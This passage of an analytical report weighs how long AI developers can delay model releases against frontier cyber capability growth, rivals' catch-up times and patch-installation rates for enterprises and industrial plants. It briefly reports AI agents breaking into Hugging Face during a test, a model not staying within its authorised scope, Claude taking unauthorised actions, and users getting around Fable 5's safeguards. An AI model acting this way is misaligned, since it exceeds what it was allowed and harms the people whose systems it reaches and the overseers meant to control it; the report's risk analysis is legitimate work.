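| 13 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | | 149.6 | No |
| 24 Nov 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | No |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 155.1 | Yes |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | | 156.2 | Yes |
| 5 Feb 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | No |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | | 158.6 | Yes |
| 7 Apr 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview (selected users only) | No score | |
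| 16 Apr 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | No |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | | 161.7 | Yes |
| 28 May 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | No |
| 9 Jun 2026 | | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Yes |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 161.1 | No |
| 24 Jul 2026 | | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | No |
| 1 Sep 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.1 | Not in the data | |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 167 | Yes |
| 22 Sep 2026 | | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not in the data | |

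On average, OpenAI launched a new top model every 49 days and Anthropic every 43 days, excluding Mythos Preview because the public could not use it. Together, the two companies' 16 launches came about three weeks apart.

This count is the least informative, though it makes patching look most hopeless. Seven of the 13 launches with a score set no record. Opus 4.7 scored lower than a model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Such a launch matters to Anthropic's customers, but it doesn't necessarily give an attacker anything new.

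### Measuring the ability to attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability more directly. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tested whether models could find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained test systems. It rated each task by how long a human expert would need, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

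In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> in *t* months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
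| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |

The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust for the period it covers. Removing any one model from the calculation gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. If the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours, on every attempt. The jump was large, though this comparison probably exaggerates it because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time.

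AISI did not give a new doubling time, because it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Its tests had become too easy to settle this, with only six tasks of eight hours or more, five of which GPT-5.5 solved every time. AISI had limited how much text a model could process per task, to keep old and new models comparable. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

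A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The results show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but they are weak evidence of whether it could break into a utility that is watching for intruders.

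OpenAI's own risk ratings give another measure. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3 Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. About seven months later, on 1 September, it rated Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical", as *Path to Astra* explains. Two ratings are too few to establish a pace, and OpenAI assigned both itself. The scale is also coarse, because GPT-5.5 came out between the two dates and didn't change the rating, although AISI found that it hacked far better than the trend predicted.

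### Which interval to use

Cyber capability is the best measure for judging a deployment delay. If a new model writes better essays or solves harder mathematics but is no better at attacking systems, a utility has as much time to patch as it did before the release. Version numbers and launch dates don't show whether a model makes a new kind of attack feasible.

The general index is a reasonable substitute when there are no cyber results. It is updated far more often than AISI's tests, and Anthropic's account of its own models suggests that general and cyber ability rise together. But the index leaves out the most important event of 2026, the appearance of Mythos Preview on 7 April. It includes only models with enough public test results, so Mythos Preview has no score and is missing from any list of record-holders.

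"Ability to attack" should include cost, because many more attackers can afford a new model that finds the same flaws for a tenth of the price. The term should also cover improvements made without a launch, since AISI's better results for Mythos Preview came from a newer version under the same name.

We should count a new generation when outsiders can first use a model to carry out attacks that earlier models could not manage, or could manage only at much greater cost. By that rule, the best available estimate of the interval is AISI's 4.7 months, rather than three weeks or a year, though the results from April suggest that 4.7 months may now be too long.

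### Has the pace changed since October?

In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

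If that rate holds, a three-month delay now covers as much progress at Anthropic as nearly six months did before October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the true speed-up. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

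Outsiders can't check much of this. Infobae reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is some support, though it comes from the company under review.

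METR's finding also depends partly on three unreleased models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. Their training finished between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the public models alone could support another reading, in which capability jumped once with Mythos and otherwise grew at the old rate.

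Public releases do not show a doubling. Epoch AI found that the record score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Extending that line to 3 September 2026 gives a record of 165.3, compared with Astra's actual score of 167. The leading model changed less often over the summer. Fable 5 held the record for about twelve weeks, compared with a median of seven, before Astra beat it by more than four points.

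The release intervals in the first table therefore don't need to be shortened yet. But METR's finding suggests that Anthropic's internal models may be pulling further ahead of its public ones. If so, the next release could be a bigger step than the dates alone would indicate. Anthropic's decision to start training its next model in January rather than November doesn't rule this out, because the three finished models already exist.

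### How soon others catch up

The time one company can gain by delaying a release depends on how soon others match its model. This follower lag is much shorter for a leading American rival than for a freely downloadable model.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei was explaining why a six-week postponement was a substantial sacrifice, so he had a reason to describe the race as close. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. For each record-holder from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the table shows the first model from a different developer to score at least as high.

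| Record-holder | Released | First match from another developer | Follower lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 days |
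| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 days |

The median lag is 96 days, which supports Amodei's "few months". Individual lags are sensitive to tiny differences in score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5.2 Pro, and counting it as a match would shorten that lag from 126 days to 56.

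For hacking, the gap can be shorter still. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was not quite as strong in AISI's tests, but it was the only other model that AISI singled out for beating the trend. Anthropic was still keeping Mythos Preview from most people at that point, but they could now use a broadly similar model. How much this helped attackers depends on OpenAI's safeguards, which are supposed to block harmful requests.

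Safeguards are much less of an obstacle with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in the period to October 2025. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up once it is no longer statistically significantly worse. Under a stricter test that required a higher score, the lag was six months.

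The longer figure fits the rest of the data better. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes almost seven months to advance that far. Counting from a model's release can give an even longer lag. No open-weight model matched GPT-5's score until April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed GPT-5.3 Codex in July, just over five months after Codex's release.

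Even these figures may understate how far open models lag on the general index. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their makers tune them to public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the frontier is further ahead than the scores show.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but warns against generalising from that result. This estimate is the most relevant here because it concerns hacking, and it agrees reasonably well with the general index. However, a lag measured on short, self-contained tasks may not hold for a long attack on a real network.

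Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between American and Chinese models provides a further check. Amodei put it at six to 12 months. Epoch AI had earlier found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Kimi K3's five-month lag is below Amodei's range but within Epoch AI's.

| Who catches up | Follower lag | Basis |
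|---|---|---|
| Another leading US company | About 3 months (23 to 126 days) | Epoch AI's scores, August 2025 to June 2026 |
| An open-weight model, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 |
| An open-weight model, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| A Chinese model | 6 to 12 months | Amodei's estimate, November 2026 |
| A Chinese model | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI, since 2023 |

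Suppose one company holds a model back for six months, and a US rival releases an equally capable one after 96 days. If attackers can get around the rival's safeguards, the last three months of the delay provide no protection. If all the leading US companies wait, attackers have to rely on an open-weight or Chinese model, and the delay can remain useful for roughly four to 12 months.

These lags come from a period when companies usually released their best models soon after finishing them. A long delay before release could lengthen the lags, because rivals often learn from a released model by studying its answers or just seeing what is possible. It could also shorten them, because a rival may already have a finished, unreleased model that is equivalent and could put it on sale the next day.

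## How long developers have held models back

Developers have held models back for between a few days and about nine months. Of the delays in the table, only Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview came with a programme for outsiders to find and fix software flaws. Most of the others gave the developer time to improve its own safeguards.

| Model | What the developer held back | Length | Stated reason | What ended the delay, or will end it |
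|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | The larger versions | About 9 months | Too dangerous to release in full | OpenAI released the last version |
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022–23) | The whole model | About 6 months | More safety testing | General release |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | General access | 63 days from the announcement, 4 months by Amodei's count | First use for defenders, better safeguards | Release of Fable 5 on 9 June |
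| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | General access, some internal work | 27 days from the first warning | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Rollout from 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | A release planned for October | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Unresolved when reported |
| New frontier models (Anthropic, November 2026) | General release | Open-ended | Weak protection against misuse | Better protection |
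| Next model (Anthropic, November 2026) | The start of training | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment | Anthropic's own judgement in January |

### What the delays were for

techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* traces the practice to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and released it in stages over the rest of the year. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made the public case for waiting. Dario Amodei led the team that had built the model, and both men later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI was worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading or abusive text. No patch exists for that, so outsiders could use the time to study the smaller versions but had nothing to repair.

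The delay of the first Claude is harder to measure. Anthropic had a working version in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and released it in March 2023. The usual figure of about six months depends on when Anthropic considered the model ready, which outsiders can't check.

The Mythos delay can be counted in two ways. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and made Fable 5, a comparable model with safeguards, generally available 63 days later. In October, Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev essay critical of the company, dates those four months from February to June.

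The four-month figure better measures what Anthropic gave up by waiting, because it includes the time before the public knew about the model. The 63 days are more relevant to defenders, because most organisations could not start preparing until the announcement.

Anthropic released Fable 5 before patching had finished. Less than three weeks earlier, most of the serious flaws it had reported still had no known patch. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* considered the cautious rollout justified but said that users had apparently got around Fable 5's safeguards shortly after the release. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

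OpenAI's delays were mainly about its own safeguards and had little to do with patching other people's systems. On 7 August, it warned that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August, OpenAI said it was responding by securing its research environments, expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and doing more work on alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. It was also responding to a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

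The 27 days between the warning and the rollout may overstate the delay, because OpenAI might not have been ready to release Astra sooner.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Patching utilities' systems would not fix that problem.

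Both companies also paused some training during the summer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources to safety work. By 1 September Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), some high-risk training environments were still awaiting a manual review or better monitoring. Such pauses can delay later models, but attackers can still use models that are already public.

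### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November

The conflicting reports about Anthropic's six-week delay all go back to one essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei announced several decisions in it, and some press accounts merged two of them.

The six-week pause applies to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January "primarily" to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

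The second decision was to pause the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests. In the sentence announcing this pause, Amodei did not say how long it would last. Johnson quoted that sentence but described both decisions together as a six-week release delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported the two decisions separately.

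Only the second, the release pause, is a deployment delay, because it affects finished models. The first postpones a model that doesn't exist yet, probably by less than six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Amodei, in a note to his essay, said smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time. The release pause is not complete either. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

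Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. He wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading developer. As described, the proposal would restrict developers' internal use of a model but would not stop them from selling it on the first day.

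Anthropic is using the extra time mainly to improve its own safety and security. Mathur reported that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

This work could still help infrastructure operators indirectly, because holding a model back doesn't protect anyone from a thief who has stolen its weights.

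### Restricted release and full withholding

The public has to wait under either arrangement, but a developer that withholds a model altogether also keeps it from outside defenders.

Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in a common pump controller, and its developer waits 90 days before general release. If the developer withholds the model and doesn't look for the flaw itself, the controller's maker learns nothing until day 90, when attackers can start looking too. If the maker instead has early access, finds the flaw on day 10 and needs 45 days to produce a patch, utilities can start installing it on day 55, 35 days before the public gets the model.

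Few industrial plants can install a patch in 35 days, though some could use the time to isolate the controller. The controller maker's early access to the model has still given plants a head start that withholding the model would not have.

Restricted release has its own risks. Every additional user could misuse the model or lose control of an account, and the developer has to decide who counts as a defender.

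OpenAI used a third arrangement for Astra. The company released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and limited the full capability to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This costs a developer less than holding the whole model back, because it can charge ordinary customers while the restriction continues, so the restriction could last much longer than a conventional delay. But it protects operators only while the safeguards work. Fable 5's safeguards apparently failed shortly after release, which is a reason not to count on this protection.

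### What a developer can afford alone

Developers say they can't hold a model back for long because rivals may overtake them, they lose revenue while they wait, and investors may object. The evidence is best for the risk of being overtaken.

Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial". Six weeks would use up roughly 44% of a typical lead, based on the median follower lag among US companies. That makes his description reasonable, although a pretraining delay may not delay release by the same amount.

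Amodei says Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". According to a magazine profile reposted by Readwise, he also called a much shorter delay "painful". Anthropic had released a new model a little late because staff spent almost a week checking whether it needed stronger protections, which it didn't.

Developers' actions are better evidence than their descriptions of those actions. The Mythos case shows that at least one company, Anthropic, could hold a model back for four months without obvious lasting damage. But Anthropic had an unusual lead when the wait began, and lost much of it once GPT-5.5 came out.

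Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed not to release a model it judged too risky until adequate safeguards were in place, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In February 2026, it dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

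The Next Web fairly described this as a weakening of the company's safety pledge. Anthropic still began holding Mythos back in the same month, by Amodei's count, but the new policy means that outsiders can't rely on such a delay, especially when the race is close and the temptation to release is strongest.

According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September out of caution, "at a real competitive cost". Neither company has published enough information to quantify its loss.

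A company seems to be under less financial pressure to release a model when it has something else to sell. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 while it held Mythos back. Delaying every new model would cost it more, because customers would have no upgrade to buy.

A developer may also lose less by delaying a release when it lacks the computing capacity to serve new customers, at least until those customers go to a rival. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra was so high in September that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

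The evidence on investors is weak. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, MSCI, a major index provider, was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

Investors may also have known about the delay already, since Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October said the company had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Techtrenches.dev noted that the prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. We can therefore infer little from the rise about how investors would react to a delay of six months or a year.

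The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Techtrenches.dev objects that outsiders can't confirm the dates, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training start. But even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something.

Some accounts also credit Amodei with estimating in May 2026 that fixing the flaws AI has uncovered would take six to 12 months. This attribution is unconfirmed, so the estimate is not a sound basis for a patching schedule. He used the same range in November for how far US companies lead Chinese ones, and in September for how soon a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

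### Longer delays under shared rules

A developer that waits alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but if all of them have to wait, none gains an advantage. Amodei made this argument in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries. He thought an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

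That is much longer than any delay in the table, but Amodei wanted the time for alignment research and wasn't proposing to hold back a finished model for two years. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. If companies kept releasing slightly better models during those two years, utilities would have more time before the most dangerous ones arrived but would still face a series of smaller increases in risk.

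Competition law is one obstacle, because companies that agree to slow down could be accused of acting as a cartel. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also favoured checkpoints over an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would have to show that it was safe before training it further or releasing it.

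A checkpoint of this kind would end once the developer's safeguards were good enough. Regulators could add a second condition, such as a minimum share of hospitals having installed a particular patch, but Amodei's published principles concern the safety of the model and the company.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in September that he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, Siddiqui reported. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for shared safety standards, arguing that they would keep more cautious developers from falling behind.

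An agreement among US companies would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less of a problem than it seems, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American models closely. If US companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would go roughly six months without new ones to learn from.

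If this is right, a coordinated delay would lengthen the follower lag and give operators more time to prepare. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a release delay would not stop Chinese developers from learning from published research or stolen secrets. ChinaTalk's figures are also estimates for conditions that nobody has tried.

Others think governments should start with domestic regulation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that this may be a good first step towards an international agreement. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei's measures are too weak and the worry about China is overstated.

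thezvi also doubts that the promised oversight will work as advertised. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access", which could help verify a delay. In practice, thezvi writes, the companies have not given them everything that phrase implies, partly to protect trade secrets. A law would need stronger access than this, or a company could announce a delay and keep working.

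### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example supports the view that a company can act responsibly without a common rule, but it doesn't show what happens when one company waits and another decides not to.

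President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). CBS News quoted him as saying that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration has still intervened when it saw a threat to national security, as when it restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June.

Amodei partly accepts the best arguments against slowing down. He calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Slowing down may also make infrastructure defenders wait for a tool that could find flaws in their own systems.

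These are strong reasons not to stop AI research for years, but weaker reasons not to hold one finished model back for three months, especially if defenders can use it in the meantime. The developer can keep doing research during such a delay, and the country keeps a model that its rivals don't have. The delay mainly hurts the developer's sales and people who would have used the model for something harmless. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many systems operators can protect in those three months.

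## Calculating whether a delay is long enough

The number of systems operators can protect during a delay depends on how long attackers wait for the capability, how long operators wait for a patch, and how long operators take to install it. Rough values exist for all three, and combining them takes simple arithmetic.

### The procedure

1. Choose the systems and the share of them that operators must protect. "Half of all hospital servers" and "95% of substation controllers" are very different targets.
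2. Estimate how many days will pass before attackers can use the capability. To begin with, assume they get it on the day the delay ends.
3. Subtract the days until there is a patch that operators of these systems can install.
4. Use an installation curve to find the share they will have patched in the days that remain. This is a survival curve turned upside down, showing the share patched by each day.
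5. Compare the result with the target. Then repeat the calculation with the follower lag, because attackers may get the capability earlier or later than the end of the delay.

Consider the claim that "a three-month delay would let defenders patch" their office systems. Suppose operators patch half of the systems within 87 days, the median in the Moody's data on exploited flaws. If the patch is ready on the first day of the delay, they will have patched about 51% after 90 days. If the patch takes 76 days to appear, as the release for the substation library did, they have 14 days left and patch about 11%.

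### A formula for installation

The percentages above come from a formula that Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used to study how AI might change the race between patching and attack:

share patched = 1 − e<sup>−*t*/144</sup>

Here *t* is the number of days since the patch became available, and e is about 2.718. The formula gives 25% after 42 days and 50% after about 100 days.

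In this model, operators patch 1/144 of the remaining vulnerable machines each day, or about 0.7%. With 1,000 vulnerable machines, they patch about seven on the first day. Once only 500 are left, they patch three or four a day.

Lohn and Jackson chose 144 because earlier research had found that, for about half of all flaws, half of the patching took place within about 100 days. For a different median, we replace 144 with that median divided by 0.693. With an 87-day median, the value is about 125.5 and the unpatched share halves every 87 days.

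The formula makes four assumptions:

- The patch is ready on day 0.
- Every unpatched machine has the same chance of being patched tomorrow, even if its owner has neglected it for a year.
- Patching goes on every day, with no maintenance windows.
- Operators eventually patch everything. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that some systems may never get the patch, but the formula leaves no room for them.

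They modelled patch writing separately. In the data they used, 78% of patches existed before the flaw became public, and their fitted curve implies that half of the rest followed within about ten days. They concluded that writing patches faster would help much less than installing them faster. That may be true of ordinary software, but it doesn't cover a library fix that takes 76 days to reach a numbered release and then has to go through a device maker.

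### Four delays worked through

The table applies the procedure to four delays. One is 42 days, the length of Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause. Another is 63 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. The other two are roughly half a year and a year.

| Share patched when the delay ends | 42 days | 63 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
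| Enterprises, patch ready on day 0 | 28% | 39% | 76% | 95% |
| Plants, patch ready on day 0 | 12% | 17% | 49% | 100% |
| Enterprises, patch ready on day 76 | 0% | 0% | 56% | 90% |
| Plants, patch ready on day 76 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 79% |

The enterprise rows use the 87-day median. The plant rows assume that each plant has one maintenance window a year and that these windows are spread evenly, so 1/365 of the plants can install the patch on any given day. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and some of the assumptions behind them are generous.

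This is especially true of the plants. The table leaves out preparation, which took 48 calendar days in AstraZeneca's estimate. If a patch is ready on day 0, adding those 48 days lowers the plant figures to 0%, 4%, 36% and 87%. The table also assumes that every plant uses its next outage to patch. Omelchenko recommends recording the share of waiting patches that staff install in each window. If that share is half, the plant figures halve, so the 100% after a year becomes 50%. Even half may be optimistic, because Microsoft found that customers had patched only about 18% of the industrial devices they could have patched.

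The exponential formula would be wrong for the plants even with the right average wait. With yearly windows, the average wait is about 183 days. An exponential curve with that average would give 21% of plants patched after 42 days and 86% after a year, instead of 12% and 100%.

For enterprises, the result depends heavily on which median we use:

| Median | What it describes | 42 days | 63 days | 180 days | 365 days |
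|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 days | Exploited flaws (Moody's) | 28% | 39% | 76% | 95% |
| 100 days | Lohn and Jackson's baseline | 25% | 35% | 71% | 92% |
| 107 days | Other flaws (Moody's) | 24% | 34% | 69% | 91% |
| 159 days | All flaws at over 500 firms, older data | 17% | 24% | 54% | 80% |

The last median comes from Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, which is based on more than three billion scanner findings and shows wide variation between firms. For flaws that defenders discover during a delay, the 107-day row is a better guide than the 87-day row.

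The formula also gives the delay needed to reach a given target. With an 87-day median and a patch ready on day 0, reaching 80% takes 202 days and reaching 90% takes 289. Reaching 95% takes another 87 days, as long as patching the first half, for a total of 376.

### When attackers get the capability

The end of the delay is the right date for step 2 if attackers can bypass the model's safeguards as soon as it is released and no rival releases an equivalent model sooner. A change in either condition can change the answer more than a few extra weeks of delay.

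A competitor's release can shorten the time a delay gives defenders to patch. If a US competitor matches the model after the median lag of 96 days, and attackers get around the competitor's safeguards, enterprises will have patched 53% of their systems by then, instead of 76% over a full 180-day delay. Plants will have patched 26% instead of 49%.

If the safeguards on all the leading models hold, attackers probably have to wait for an open-weight model. The next table uses a 63-day delay, a follower lag of 150 days (within AISI's range for cyber tasks) and a patch that is ready on day 0.

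| Assumption | Days available | Enterprises | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards fail on release | 63 | 39% | 17% |
| The safeguards hold, and the open-weight developer advances independently | 150 | 70% | 41% |
| The safeguards hold, and the open-weight developer needs the released model to learn from | 213 | 82% | 58% |

If the open-weight developer advances independently, the delay doesn't lengthen attackers' wait, which would have been 150 days even if the leading company had released its model immediately. If the open-weight developer starts catching up only after the release, the delay lengthens the wait by the full 63 days.

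Adding the follower lag to the delay therefore means assuming that the safeguards hold and that followers learn mainly from released models. The second assumption has some support from ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would fall further behind without American models to follow. Fable 5's safeguards apparently failed, which is evidence against the first assumption, so it is safer to start with the 63-day row.

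### Testing the formula on real patching data

In the Qualys survival curve for 2025, 35% of instances of exploited flaws were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. The exponential formula can match that point exactly, but it fits the rest of the curve badly.

| Share still open | Qualys data | Exponential matched at day 28 | Same, with 9% never patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 68.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
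| Day 28 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Day 91 | 20.6% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Day 182 | 13.4% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Day 364 | 9.0% | 0.0001% | 9.0% |

The exponential curve falls towards zero, while the real one flattens out with about 9% of instances still open. The formula predicts that about 600 of the 527 million instances in the data would be open after a year, compared with the 47 million that Qualys counted. Organisations had already closed about 14% of the instances by the day of the listing, but allowing for this raises the exponential curve's day-91 figure to only 4.7%.

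Adding a never-patched share corrects the end of the curve but not the middle. At day 91, twice as many instances were still open as the adjusted formula gives, probably because it applies a single rate to systems that organisations patch at very different speeds. For the individual flaws that Qualys examined, the median repair time was consistently under 14 days on office computers and similar devices, but often months on network equipment, application servers and backup systems.

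If a measured curve exists for these systems, it is therefore better to read the share directly from it. The formula is useful when we have only a median.

When we do use the formula, we can at least include a never-patched share, *c*:

share patched = (1 − *c*) × (1 − e<sup>−*t*/*k*</sup>)

The number *k* sets the speed of patching. In the next table, *k* is adjusted so that operators have still patched half of all systems by day 87, which keeps the median the same across the comparison.

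| Never patched | 42 days | 63 days | 180 days | 365 days | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 39% | 76% | 95% | 289 days |
| 9% | 29% | 40% | 74% | 88% | 492 days |
| 25% | 31% | 41% | 67% | 74% | Never |

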